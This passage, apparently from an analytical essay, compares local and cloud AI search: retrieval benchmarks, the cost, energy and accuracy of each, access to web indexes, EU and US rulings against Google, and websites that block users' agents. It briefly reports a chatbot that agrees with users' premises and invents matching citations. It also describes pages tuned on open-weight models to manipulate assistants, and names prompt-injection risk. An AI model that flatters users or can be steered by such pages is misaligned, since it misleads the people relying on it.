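As the collection grew, the system ranked the right passages lower because more of the other passages looked plausible. With a million passages, it left about 13% of the right ones out of the top ten.

Search was fast once the embeddings were ready. A typical query took 9 milliseconds with 1,000 passages and 41 with a million. An approximate index, which compares the query with only the most promising part of the collection, cut the time for a million passages to 11 milliseconds but lowered the score from 0.736 to 0.719. Computing the embeddings takes longer, but keyword search can fill in until they are ready. A cheaper laptop with no graphics processor produced identical scores but took 18 minutes instead of three to prepare 100,000 passages.

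The score of 0.910 is absolute, and Zerhoudi and colleagues did not run a web search engine on the same questions. The experiment therefore doesn't support their description of the results as more than 91% of "remote-equivalent quality" for collections of up to 100,000 documents. A cloud service using the same embedding model on the same passages would also score 0.910, and one with a better model would probably score higher. If each question had one right passage, a system that ranked it first three quarters of the time and second otherwise would score about 0.91.

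The score also depends heavily on the collection. The same method scored 0.888 on 10,000 Wikipedia passages, 0.784 on 50,000 medical abstracts, 0.640 on about 5,000 scientific abstracts and 0.545 on 10,000 financial passages. Adding keyword search helped slightly with the medical and scientific collections, where it matched drug names and other technical terms that the embedding model missed.

The main test was easier than searching a real laptop because the answer was always there and most of the randomly chosen passages had nothing to do with the question. The employee's laptop may hold three drafts of her contract and dozens of emails about her leave, some of them out of date. An assistant could easily rank an old draft above the signed version.

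An office worker's files can also contain more than 100,000 passages. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite research that found between 30,000 and 190,000 files in office workers' personal collections, and one long contract can produce dozens of passages. But the employee needs to search only one folder, which probably holds a few thousand passages at most. At that size, a laptop should usually find the clause. It can't find a statute she never saved, which is why Zerhoudi and colleagues consider scope the main limit of local search.

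### Answering from the documents

To test answers, Zerhoudi and colleagues gave five models the same 300 questions, each with the five Wikipedia passages that the laptop had ranked highest out of 10,000. Four of the models ran on the laptop, and the fifth, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, ran in the cloud. An answer counted as correct if it contained the expected words. Only 147 of the questions came with expected words, so the scores cover about half of the test.

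| Model | Where it ran | Answers with the expected words | Typical time to write an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Laptop | 51% | 1.6 seconds |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Laptop | 53% | 2.2 seconds |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Laptop | 56% | 4.0 seconds |
| Gemma 4 E4B, about 4 billion | Laptop | 10% | 10.5 seconds |
| gpt-4o-mini | Cloud | 60% | 0.9 seconds |

The difference between 56% and 60% is about six questions out of 147, which could easily be chance. The true gap might be zero or several times larger. The scoring is also crude, since it gives full marks to an answer that mentions the right name but says something false about it, and none to a correct answer in different words. Gemma's 10% may partly reflect this scoring, although Zerhoudi and colleagues suspect that the model often hedged or refused to answer.

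The cloud model in the comparison was weak. OpenAI released gpt-4o-mini in 2024 as a small, cheap model, and people who use a chatbot to search in late 2026 get much better ones. It also had to work from the five passages the laptop retrieved, so the experiment compared only how well the two models wrote answers, not how well local and cloud systems search. If the right passage was missing, neither model was likely to answer correctly.

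Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps might be larger for longer answers, conversations and accurate citation. The employee's first question, about her notice period, resembles the ones in the test. But answering a question such as "Did my manager follow the procedure in the handbook?" requires passages from different documents and some reasoning about dates.

Small models have particular trouble with long documents and multi-step instructions. Saad-Falcon and Narayan address this with MinionS, in which a cloud model splits the task into simple questions about short pieces of the document, a local model answers them in parallel, and the cloud model combines the answers. In their tests, MinionS recovered 97.9% of the accuracy of the cloud model GPT-4o at less than a fifth of the cost. MinionS has the same privacy weakness as Perplexity's hybrid feature, because the cloud model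 receives whatever the local model extracts.

### The claim that local models can answer 88.7% of queries

Supporters of local AI often cite a much larger study, *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), which tested more than 20 local models on about a million single questions. Half were real messages to ChatGPT, nearly all the rest were reasoning problems, and a small share came from two multiple-choice exams. *Intelligence per Watt* reported that local models could answer 88.7% of the questions.

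A question counted as answerable if at least one of the models got it right. For the reasoning problems and exams, that meant matching a reference answer. For the chat messages, another language model acted as judge, comparing the local model's reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model. The local model passed if the judge rated its reply at least as good. The paper names GPT-4o as the judge in one place and Qwen3-235B in another. If Qwen3-235B was the judge, it was comparing other models' replies with its own.

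Counting a question as correct if any of 20 models gets it right makes the result look better than any user could expect, because nobody knows in advance which model will be right. One of the exams offers ten options per question. If 20 models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right 88% of the time. The closeness to 88.7% is a coincidence, and real models do much better than guessing. A program that sends each question to the most suitable model could capture some of the benefit, but it would have to choose before seeing the answers.

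The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, succeeded on 71.3% of the questions. It can run on a desktop Mac with 128 GB of memory. Qwen3-14B, which fits on much more ordinary machines, succeeded on 60%. Both results are far above the 23.2% that the best local model reached in 2023.

The results also varied by subject. On legal questions, gpt-oss-120b passed 87% of the time on chat messages, 62% on one exam and 44% on the other, a graduate-level exam. This suggests a local model is more reliable at explaining what a notice period is than at resolving a difficult point of employment law.

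None of the models in the main study could search. The 88.7% therefore measures what local models know and how well they reason, not how often a local assistant would find the current law and apply it correctly.

### Research on the web

A later study of OpenJarvis, the framework for running a personal assistant locally, comes closer to this. *Personal AI, On Personal Devices* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2026) compares local and cloud models on eight sets of tasks, three of which involve research. GAIA consists of factual questions that require several steps and often a web search, and only an exact answer counts as correct. LiveResearchBench and DeepResearchBench require longer reports that combine many sources. The local models could use the web, so these tasks test something like hybrid search.

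| Model | Where it runs | GAIA | LiveResearchBench | DeepResearchBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Cloud | 62.0 | 90.0 | 90.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | Cloud | 33.3 | 96.2 | 95.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cloud | 51.3 | 92.5 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Local | 55.0 | 90.5 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Local | 55.7 | 86.9 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Local | 35.0 | 77.5 | 75.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Local | 28.2 | 51.0 | 22.6 |

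Across all eight sets, Qwen3.5-122B averaged 80.3%, only 3.2 percentage points behind Claude Opus 4.6, the best cloud model in the study. But at the precision used in the study, its parameters alone take up about 120 GB of memory, several times what most laptops have. The study's sample set-up for a Mac Mini with 24 GB uses a Gemma 4 model about the size of the one in the last row. The bottom two rows are therefore the relevant comparison for most people, and there the gap is 19 points or more on every research test.

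The software around a model matters almost as much as the model. When Qwen3.5-9B replaced Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenClaw assistant and nothing else changed, the score on GAIA fell from 58.0% to 19.2%. OpenClaw's instructions, tool descriptions and memory settings suited the cloud model. Qwen3.5-9B scored 41.5% with OpenJarvis settings chosen for it. Someone who tries a local model in an assistant designed for a cloud model may therefore greatly underestimate the local model.

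OpenJarvis can also adjust itself by having a leading cloud model review records of tasks that the local model failed and suggest changes to its instructions, tools, settings or training. The system keeps a change only if it improves results on separate test tasks. This raised the best score for Qwen3.5-9B on LiveResearchBench from 77.5% to 91.0%, and the finished assistant no longer needed the cloud model. But some of the test tasks came from standard benchmarks, so the gain could be smaller on an ordinary person's questions. A user who tunes the system on her own failed tasks also has to either send redacted versions of them to the cloud model or use a larger local model instead, which may give worse results.

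*On AI-assisted Web Search*, a sequel to the 2026 tutorial on building a local search tool, explains that a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, a problem that benchmark scores can hide. Many programs set a low limit to save memory. The tutorial's software allows 16,384 tokens by default, which a few long web pages can fill. When the limit is reached, some programs stop with an error, while others drop part of the text and give a poor answer without telling the user why. A higher limit takes more memory, so someone with a 16 GB computer may have to choose between a more precise version of the model and one that can read more pages.

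The tutorial's author used the tool for a couple of months, mostly with a 27-billion-parameter model, and was often impressed. It once traced a Bill Gates quotation that the cloud assistant Claude had failed to trace. The author warns that such successes are easier to remember than failures, and still uses ordinary search most of the time. Searching with the tool was slower because it opened pages one at a time and read each one before deciding what to do next.

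Local models are even harder to use on phones. *Less Is More* (Oliveira, 2026) describes five days spent adding small models to a word game for Android. The models ignored the required format, miscounted letters and slipped into English when they should have used another language. Oliveira had planned for the model to create whole puzzles, but finally had it write only three short hints about a word from a prepared list, with a fallback in case it failed. Although the game didn't involve search, a model that searches also has to write its requests in an exact format, often many times in a row. Of the two models Oliveira kept, the stronger needs a phone with at least 8 GB of memory and the weaker needs 2 GB.

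### How far local models trail the cloud

Estimates of how far local models lag behind cloud models depend on the computer running the local model. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the leading cloud models with the best models that fit on a single top gaming graphics card, which cost just under $2,500. The local models trailed by 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI added that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests.

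The best open-weight models of any size are closer to the leading closed models. In May 2026 Epoch AI put their average lag since January at four months, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that two recent open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the same coding and agent tasks as the leading closed models. But models of this kind usually need a server or several expensive graphics cards. The user can control them on rented hardware, as in the earlier example, but not on her own laptop.

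*The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) predicted that one gaming card would run a model as good as GLM 5.2, a slightly older model, in roughly 18 months. Osman's company has an interest in local AI, so the forecast may be optimistic. Even so, it implies a longer wait than Epoch AI's 6 to 12 months, since GLM 5.2 was probably behind the best closed models.

A year's lag matters less for some tasks than for others. Saad-Falcon and Narayan consider local models nearly good enough for chat and simple retrieval, but think cloud models are still better for browsing the web as an agent and writing code. If a year-old model could already find and explain a notice clause, a newer one would be little improvement. The employee would notice the lag more if she asked the assistant to compare recent court decisions.

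### Mistakes in cloud AI search

Cloud services also get many questions wrong. In the OpenJarvis study, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 38% of the GAIA questions and GPT 5.4 missed two thirds. GAIA is deliberately difficult, and exact-match scoring counts a right answer as wrong if it is in the wrong form, so these are not error rates for everyday searches.

Two studies from 2025 tested AI tools with questions about news. In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of 1,600 queries. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists in 18 countries assess about 3,000 replies from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found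 at least one significant problem in 45% of the replies, serious problems with sources in 31% and major factual errors in 20%.

These figures are probably too high for the services people use now. Willison, a software developer who had long advised against using chatbots as search engines, changed his mind in 2025 and called ChatGPT's search with GPT-5 "shockingly good". In August 2026 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT's paid plans to make it more reliable with facts.

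Some errors come from what the assistant reads, and better models only partly solve that. Willison discusses an example from the digital literacy expert Mike Caulfield, in which Google's AI Mode usually recognised a common piece of misinformation but occasionally repeated it. The wrong reply accurately summarised pages that were wrong. Willison also quotes the writer Ben Stolovitz, who complains that ChatGPT readily agrees with whatever premise he gives it and supplies citations to match.

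Neither of the news studies included a local assistant, so they can't show whether local or cloud assistants are more accurate. A local assistant that reads the same web pages as a cloud assistant can repeat the same misinformation, and a smaller model is probably more likely to misread those pages. The employee should open the cited page before relying on either assistant's answer about her dismissal.

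### Pages written for AI answers

Website owners have long adjusted their pages to rank higher in search engines. Many now also try to appear in AI answers, a practice called generative engine optimisation (GEO). In an early experiment reported in *GEO*, Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2024) rewrote web pages and measured how much of the resulting AI answers drew on them. Adding quotations, statistics and references raised a page's visibility by up to 40%, while repeating keywords did little. Good pages often contain statistics and references, but sales pages, such as a law firm's, can contain them too.

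AI agents can also favor pages written to rank well in ordinary search engines. Willison quotes Anthropic's account of building its research tool, in which human testers noticed that early versions consistently chose content farms over better sources that ranked lower, such as academic PDFs. Content farms are sites that mass-produce articles to attract searches. Anthropic helped solve the problem by adding advice on judging sources to the agents' instructions.

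The owner of a local assistant can add similar advice, for example to prefer government guidance and ignore pages that sell legal services. A cloud provider can do more because it sees which tricks are spreading across millions of searches and can respond for all its users at once. Promptwatch, a company that helps websites appear in AI answers, tracks the searches ChatGPT runs for a set of test questions. On 8 August 2026, the share of those searches restricted to particular websites jumped from under 1% to about 16%. Promptwatch later reported that ChatGPT had also become much less likely to use Reddit. These changes may well improve the answers, but users have no say in them.

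Local assistants have a weakness that closed models do not, because anyone can download the same open-weight model and test versions of a page on it until one works. That page will then keep working until users change models. People run many different models with different instructions, which gives some protection because few spammers will bother to target each one. In hybrid search, though, a page that fools the provider's ranking still reaches the local assistant. Searches of the user's own files mostly avoid the problem.

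### Outages and discontinued services

A fully local search works on a plane, in a hospital with poor reception and during a provider's outage. ChatGPT, for example, was partly unavailable for much of 10 June 2025.

A cloud service can also close permanently. In February 2025, Humane shut down the servers behind its AI Pin, a wearable assistant, less than a year after the first customers received theirs. The device lost almost all its functions. But when Google discontinued its Desktop search program in 2011, people could keep using the copies they had installed, though without security fixes.

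A local system can fail when the laptop runs out of memory or battery, or when an update to one component breaks another. As with security updates, the employee would have to deal with these faults herself.

### Cost and energy

In the OpenJarvis study, Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $0.009 per query, roughly 800 times as much as Qwen3.5-122B on a local machine, not counting the price of the machine. At that rate, a $2,500 graphics card would pay for itself after about 280,000 queries. Someone who made 100 queries a day would need more than seven years to recover the price, even if electricity were free and they already had a computer for the card. People who run agents all day would recover it much sooner. For someone who already owns a suitable laptop, a small local model costs almost nothing extra.

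Zerhoudi and colleagues measured the energy their M1 laptop used over 100 questions in each of three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Laptop's energy per query | Time per query |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini answers without any retrieval | 0.58 milliwatt-hours | 2.8 seconds |
| The laptop retrieves, gpt-4o-mini answers | 0.40 milliwatt-hours | 1.2 seconds |
| The laptop retrieves and answers with Qwen2.5-7B | 27.4 milliwatt-hours | 4.4 seconds |

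The fully local arrangement was the slowest. Zerhoudi and colleagues point out elsewhere that local retrieval is about a hundred times faster than a call to gpt-4o-mini, but that figure compares the time to find a list of passages with the time to write an answer.

The fully local arrangement also used 47 times as much of the laptop's energy as sending the question to the cloud. Each query uses 27.4 milliwatt-hours, about 0.2% of a phone battery's capacity, so a few queries have little effect, but a long session would noticeably drain a laptop.

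The measurements don't include the energy used by OpenAI's servers or the network. Zerhoudi and colleagues therefore quote a published estimate of about 400 milliwatt-hours for a GPT-4o query, which would make the local search more than 14 times as efficient. But GPT-4o is a much larger model than the gpt-4o-mini they tested, and they call the comparison approximate.

Much of any energy saving comes from using a smaller model, and a provider can run small models too. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that a data-centre chip delivered 1.6 to 2.3 times as much accuracy per unit of energy as a high-end Mac running the same models one question at a time. Processing 64 questions together made the data-centre chip another 11 to 20 times as efficient, but a laptop with one user rarely has many questions to process at once. If a provider answered the employee's simple questions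 with a small model, it might well use less energy than her laptop.

The laptop's figures also cover only the queries. They exclude the energy for computing the embeddings, which took 48 minutes on the M1 for a million passages, and the energy for manufacturing a new computer for someone whose old one is too slow.

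## Who controls the web index that local assistants use

The third premise is that running the search on the device moves power over the results to the user. The strongest objection is that in hybrid search, the owner of the index still decides what the device can choose from.

A laptop can't avoid the problem by copying the web. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured how fast their test laptop could compute embeddings. At that speed, it would need about 18 years to process 200 billion pages, a conservative estimate of the size of Google's index, even if each page had only one passage. The embeddings alone would fill about 300 terabytes.

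### A page in fortieth place

Suppose 1,000 pages in a provider's index match the employee's query about dismissal during sick leave, and the provider returns the ten it ranks highest. The page that would help her most, a trade union's guide to cases like hers, is fortieth in the provider's ranking. Even if the assistant on her laptop puts the ten pages in the perfect order for her needs, she won't see the guide.

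The assistant can ask for more results. Say the ten pages she would find most useful are in positions 2, 5, 9, 14, 23, 40, 58, 110, 300 and 720. The provider charges half a cent for every ten results, and an average page takes up 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 words) of the model's input.

| Results fetched | How many of her ten best pages they include | Charge | Tokens needed to read them all |
|---|---|---|---|
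| 10 | 3 | 0.5 cents | 20,000 |
| 20 | 4 | 1 cent | 40,000 |
| 50 | 6, including the union's guide | 2.5 cents | 100,000 |
| 100 | 7 | 5 cents | 200,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 50 cents | 2 million |

Fifty results are enough to recover the guide, and the charge is trivial, but reading them all is harder because the do-it-yourself search tool's default limit of 16,384 tokens is about a sixth of what 50 pages need. The assistant would have to use titles and the provider's short extracts to choose which pages to open, so the provider would still influence the choice. Opening all 50 would also reveal her interest in the subject to 50 websites. Many providers stop returning results long before the thousandth.

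A second index may rank the guide higher. If each engine independently had a 30% chance of placing it in the top ten, at least one of two engines would do so 51% of the time, and at least one of three 66% of the time. The real gain is probably smaller, because engines use similar ranking criteria and some resell the same index. Each additional engine also receives her query.

Often the easiest remedy is to change the query, which the assistant controls even though the provider ranks the results. A search for "trade union advice dismissed while off sick" might move the guide from fortieth place to second. A local assistant can write several such queries from what it finds in her contract. It can also go directly to sites it knows, such as the labour ministry's, and follow links from there.

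This considerably weakens the objection for ordinary questions. It doesn't help, and the user needs another index, if the assistant doesn't detect that something is missing, or if the provider never crawled the page or has removed it.

### Who runs the indexes, and on what terms

Few organisations run an index of the general web. Google and Microsoft's Bing have the largest in Western countries. Brave, which makes a browser, and Mojeek, a small British company, also crawl the web themselves. Many other search engines depend on these companies. DuckDuckGo gets most of its ordinary results from Bing, and Startpage's come largely from Google. Ecosia, from Germany, and Qwant, from France, have started a joint European index, which began serving some French queries in 2025. Newer companies such as Exa sell search designed for AI agents.

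An assistant normally queries an index through an application programming interface (API), which returns results as data instead of a web page. For years, small developers could buy raw search results from Bing this way. Microsoft closed its Bing Search APIs on 11 August 2025, though some large customers kept access under separate contracts. It directed everyone else to Grounding with Bing Search, which connects Bing to an AI agent on Microsoft's cloud. The developer gets the agent's answer with links but not the raw results, so hybrid search is impossible because the user's device has nothing to rank.

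Google sells a similar service that connects its search to its own Gemini models. Its older API offers plain results, at most 100 per query, but Google has closed it to new customers and told existing ones to move by January 2027. Google's terms forbid automated access that ignores the instructions on its site, which bar robots from its results pages. In 2025 it began requiring browsers to run JavaScript to load results, which stops simple scrapers. That December it sued SerpApi, a company that collects and resells Google's results.

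Such measures also affect SearXNG, which reads search engines' ordinary results pages. Engines may block even a copy that only one person uses if that person's assistant sends several queries for every question.

Brave sells plain search results. In early 2026 it charged about $5 for a thousand requests, each returning up to 20 results. At that price, 100 requests a day would cost about $15 a month. For someone who already owns a suitable laptop, searching the index could cost more than running the model. The supplier also needs an account to charge, so it can link the queries to one customer unless a company in between pools requests from many users.

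The user of a local assistant can therefore find an index, but the biggest ones may not be available on terms that let her device rank the results. Switching suppliers is easy as long as another exists. Microsoft gave developers about three months' notice that it was closing its search APIs.

### Public, shared and downloaded collections

A public index would reduce this dependence. The EU funds one through the OpenWebSearch.EU project. Hendriksen, Dinzinger and colleagues described a prototype in *The Open Web Index* (2024). They intended it as shared infrastructure from which developers could select the parts they need. *The WebKurator.de Platform* (2026), which also received project funding, describes a platform for curating web pages by region and topic. Such a collection could suit the employee, who needs her own country's employment law and little else from the web.

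If an index is published as files, the device could also download only the parts that list pages containing "dismissal" and "sick", and search them itself. The host would not rank anything, though it could often work out the search words from the parts requested. The user would have more control over the results but a poorer selection of pages, because the Open Web Index is still far smaller than Google's.

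Common Crawl, a non-profit, publishes a new crawl of the web about once a month. Recent crawls typically contain a little over 2 billion pages, roughly 1% of an index of 200 billion. A crawl is more useful than that percentage suggests, because a small share of pages answers most questions. Tiptoe's pages came from a cleaned-up Common Crawl collection. But a crawl's text alone takes up several terabytes even when compressed, and Common Crawl lets people look up pages by web address but doesn't provide a search engine for the text. Many news publishers also block its crawler, so a crawl might well lack the articles about the employee's company.

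Peer-to-peer search divides the work among volunteers. In YaCy, a free program first released in 2003, each computer crawls some pages and stores part of a common index, and the computers pass queries to one another. The project has reported about 1.4 billion documents and about 600 active computers. No company can shut the network down or sell the top positions in its search results. However, searches can be slow, volunteers' computers join and leave, and spammers can take part as easily as anyone else.

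For some subjects the user can download everything she needs. The text of English Wikipedia, which has over 7 million articles, takes up about 25 gigabytes when compressed. Researchers often use a 2018 edition split into 21 million passages of 100 words. The test laptop would need about 17 hours to compute embeddings for all of them, and the embeddings would take up 32 gigabytes. After that, nobody else can see or influence a search. Several governments also let people download their legislation in bulk, so the employee could add the statute that her fully local search lacked. She would have to keep it up to date, and she still wouldn't learn from it how her employer has treated other sick staff.

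### The EU order on Google's search data

Regulators are trying to make the big indexes less dominant. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gave Google two binding orders under the Digital Markets Act, a law that puts special obligations on the largest platforms. One order concerns search data and the other Android phones (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026).

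The first order requires Google to share records of the queries its users type, the results they see, where each result ranks and what they click. It does not require Google to open its index or reveal its ranking software. A rival can use the records to learn which pages are worth crawling and which results satisfy people. Google handles more than 90% of searches in Europe, so no competitor can collect anything similar.

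Google had offered a search dataset since March 2024, but filtered it strictly. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the dataset included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed the identical text in the previous 13 months. The data was on average four and a half months old when a customer received it. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on search data, Google's proposal removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries, and rivals made no meaningful use of it. The filter would probably have kept "dismissal during sick leave" but removed the same query with a medium-sized employer's name added. Small search engines most need help with rare queries, because too few of their own users type them.

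To qualify under the new rules, a company must offer a search service in the EU, which can be a chatbot that searches the web, and have at least 50,000 monthly users there. It must also have operated for two years or raised more than €50 million. An independent auditor has to approve its safeguards before it receives any data, again within six months, and then every year. Google can charge what the sharing costs it plus a reasonable return, with an extra margin in exceptional cases. Each company can receive data for up to five years. It may use the data to improve its search, but not to train general-purpose AI models or systematically copy Google's results.

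The order requires Google to anonymise the records in three main steps:

1. Google removes names, internet addresses, exact times and other details that connect one query to another, so that nobody can readily see which searches came from the same person.
2. It deletes queries that are unusually long or contain rare terms, such as full names, passwords and street addresses.
3. It makes details such as location less precise, and deletes records where necessary, until every user belongs to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. For 95% of users the group has at least 29,000 people.

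The contracts also require recipients to keep the data separate from other datasets, delete it after a set period and never try to identify anyone.

Google appealed against both orders in late September. Its senior director for competition, Oliver Bethell, said the company would have to share "people's private search history without sufficient anonymisation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. He pointed out that people search about their medical worries and close relationships. Google also objects that its users would not know about the sharing or consent to it.

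The Commission replies that Google will share no account information or search histories. This is a good answer to the comparison with AOL's log, because Thelma Arnold's search for "numb fingers" would be one record among millions, with no link to her other searches.

But a single query can sometimes identify a person. The figure of 1,000 refers to people who share a location, device type and language, not to people who typed the same words. A short query of common words might therefore pass the filters even if only one person ever typed it. Dropping Google's 30-person rule creates this risk, though the rule also removed nearly everything rivals needed while protecting users well. The Commission relies on contracts and audits to control the remaining risk and will review the measures every two years. It doesn't ask users for consent because it considers the data anonymous.

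EU orders require Google to start sharing search data in January 2027. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that the company has challenged the orders at the EU General Court in Luxembourg. Google also asked the court to suspend them in the meantime, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026).

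A user's own local assistant gains nothing directly, because it has one user instead of 50,000 and no auditor. The data would be of little use to it anyway, since records of old clicks can't supply the pages for a new question. The assistant could benefit indirectly if the data helps a company such as Brave or Ecosia build a better index and sell plain results from it. A good alternative to Google would be particularly useful where Google's own interests affect its ranking. A week after the two orders, the Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

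### Opening Android to other assistants

The second order helps local assistants more, although it covers what they can do on a phone, not what they can find on the web. About 60% of mobile users in the EU have Android phones, and Google reserves many of the system's most useful features for its own assistant, Gemini. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on Android lists 11 features that Google must open to competitors free of charge.

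Three of the 11 matter most here. Other companies' assistants will be able to use one central system to search the data that apps store on the phone, if the app and the user have agreed to share it. They will be able to use the models that come with the phone, such as Gemini Nano, on the same terms as Google's services. They will also be able to install their own models and run them with the same access to the phone's memory and processor. Today a small company's assistant might run a good local model and still be unable to find the employee's contract, because it would have to arrange access with each app separately.

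Google must make most of these changes in Android 18, by 1 August 2027. It has until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time.

Google says the order weakens important security protections. The concern is reasonable, because an assistant that can read and act in many apps is more dangerous if it is malicious or is manipulated through prompt injection. The Commission allows Google to require certification for the five most sensitive features, which include central access to app data. Independent organisations will certify assistants alongside Google, which must publish the final rules by May 2027. Certification could be a barrier for people who build assistants for their own use and for volunteer projects that can't afford it. Most people will install a finished product, and they should have more to choose from.

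### The American search remedies

In August 2024 a federal judge in Washington, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he ordered Google to share some search data with "qualified competitors" and sell them search results, but he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser.

His order goes further than the European one in two respects. Google must give competitors a one-time list of the web addresses in its index, with some information about each page but not the pages themselves. This would help them decide what to crawl. Google must also supply them with live search results for five years, on ordinary commercial terms, while they build their own systems.

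A hybrid search needs live results. A company that makes a local assistant might be able to buy them and pass them to its users' devices if it met security standards and showed that it planned to compete with Google in search, but an individual could not qualify.

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to postpone the data sharing and the sale of results. The Justice Department and a group of states appealed the following month. A company that plans to rely on either remedy could lose it on appeal, and even if the order stands, the supply of results is temporary.

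### Websites that block users' agents

An index gives the assistant a page's address, but the website's owner can still block the assistant. The leading dispute over this is between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can find and buy products on Amazon through the user's own account. Amazon objected, and in March 2026 it won a court order that kept the assistant out while the case continued.

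The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled that order on 4 August. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law that prohibits unauthorised access to computers. The question was who accessed Amazon's computers. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that Comet runs on the user's machine and requests Amazon's pages like any other browser. The assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

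The Ninth Circuit concluded that the user accesses Amazon, using Perplexity's assistant as a tool. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminally liable for using agents. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the result but notes that it is narrow. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws.

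Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. In an amended complaint from 21 September, Amazon relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon had also just blocked Muse, a new assistant from Meta, and told customers that unauthorised agents violate its conditions of use.

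The court's reasoning should apply even more clearly to a local assistant, because Comet depends on instructions from Perplexity's servers, whereas with a local model no company takes part in the visit. But this also leaves only the user responsible. The court said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. Amazon has little reason to sue a customer over a small purchase, but it could close her account, which would be enough to discourage most people.

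Amazon objects partly on security grounds, saying that Muse does not identify itself, seems to store customers' login details and collects data from their accounts. Meta says the agent can use a password without seeing it. Amazon also compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits a company that sells a shopping service better than it fits a person using her own software at a shop where she already has an account.

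Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep agents out. It earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, much of it from sponsored products in its search results, and an agent that goes straight to the right product may ignore them. Kapoor and colleagues predicted that platforms would block users' agents to protect this kind of income.

Smaller websites have a stronger case. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in 2025 that bots accounted for about 35% of its page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic, because they request obscure pages that its servers don't keep ready. Most of those bots were probably collecting text in bulk. One person's assistant puts far less strain on a site, but millions of them together could still strain it. If a thousand people need the union's guide, a cloud provider can download it once and answer them all from its copy, but their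 local assistants would each download it separately.

Publishers' lost income may be harder to replace. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of Google searches that showed an AI summary, compared with 15% of those without one. A local assistant that reports the answer affects publishers in much the same way. If they respond by putting up paywalls or blocking all visitors that behave like programs, hybrid search will have fewer pages to work with, regardless of who owns the index.

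Websites could let well-behaved assistants in if they could recognise them. An assistant could sign its requests cryptographically, much as Kapoor and colleagues propose with their agent credentials, and a site could then limit how many pages it opens or charge it a small fee. But sites could also refuse a recognised assistant more easily, and a signature that stays the same across visits would let websites track the user.

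## Personalisation with a profile kept on the device

After an index supplies some pages, the assistant has to rank them, and two people who type the same words may need different rankings. Providers personalise results with a profile, a record of what each user seems to like. A local assistant can keep the profile on the user's laptop, where she can read and change it. How much she gains from this depends first on what the profile records.

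### What people click, say and endorse on reflection

Lazar and colleagues distinguish revealed preferences, the choices people make among the options they notice, from considered preferences, the choices they would make with good information, more options and enough self-control. Stated preferences, what people say they want, may match either or neither.

Late at night, the employee on sick leave keeps opening forum posts by people who kept their jobs after a long illness. If the assistant asked, she would say she wants plain advice for employees and nothing discouraging. But after more thought she would probably also want to read about a ruling that upheld the dismissal of someone in her position, because her employer's lawyers will have read about it.

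*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared a social media feed ranked by users' likely reactions with one ranked by what they said they wanted. The feed ranked by likely reactions contained more emotional, partisan and hostile posts and did not serve users' stated preferences.

Companies rely on clicks partly because collecting them requires no effort from the user. Nobody can observe a user's considered preferences directly, but an assistant can get closer to them by asking her at a calm moment, showing her what it has concluded and letting her correct it.

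### Learning from one person or from millions

A provider can predict what someone will want when she first searches a subject. If thousands of people who asked about dismissal during illness stopped searching after they opened the same union guide, the provider can put that guide near the top of her results. The only search history on her laptop is her own, which contains no such searches. But her contract is also on the laptop, so the local assistant can use it to identify that a page about fixed-term contracts applies to her.

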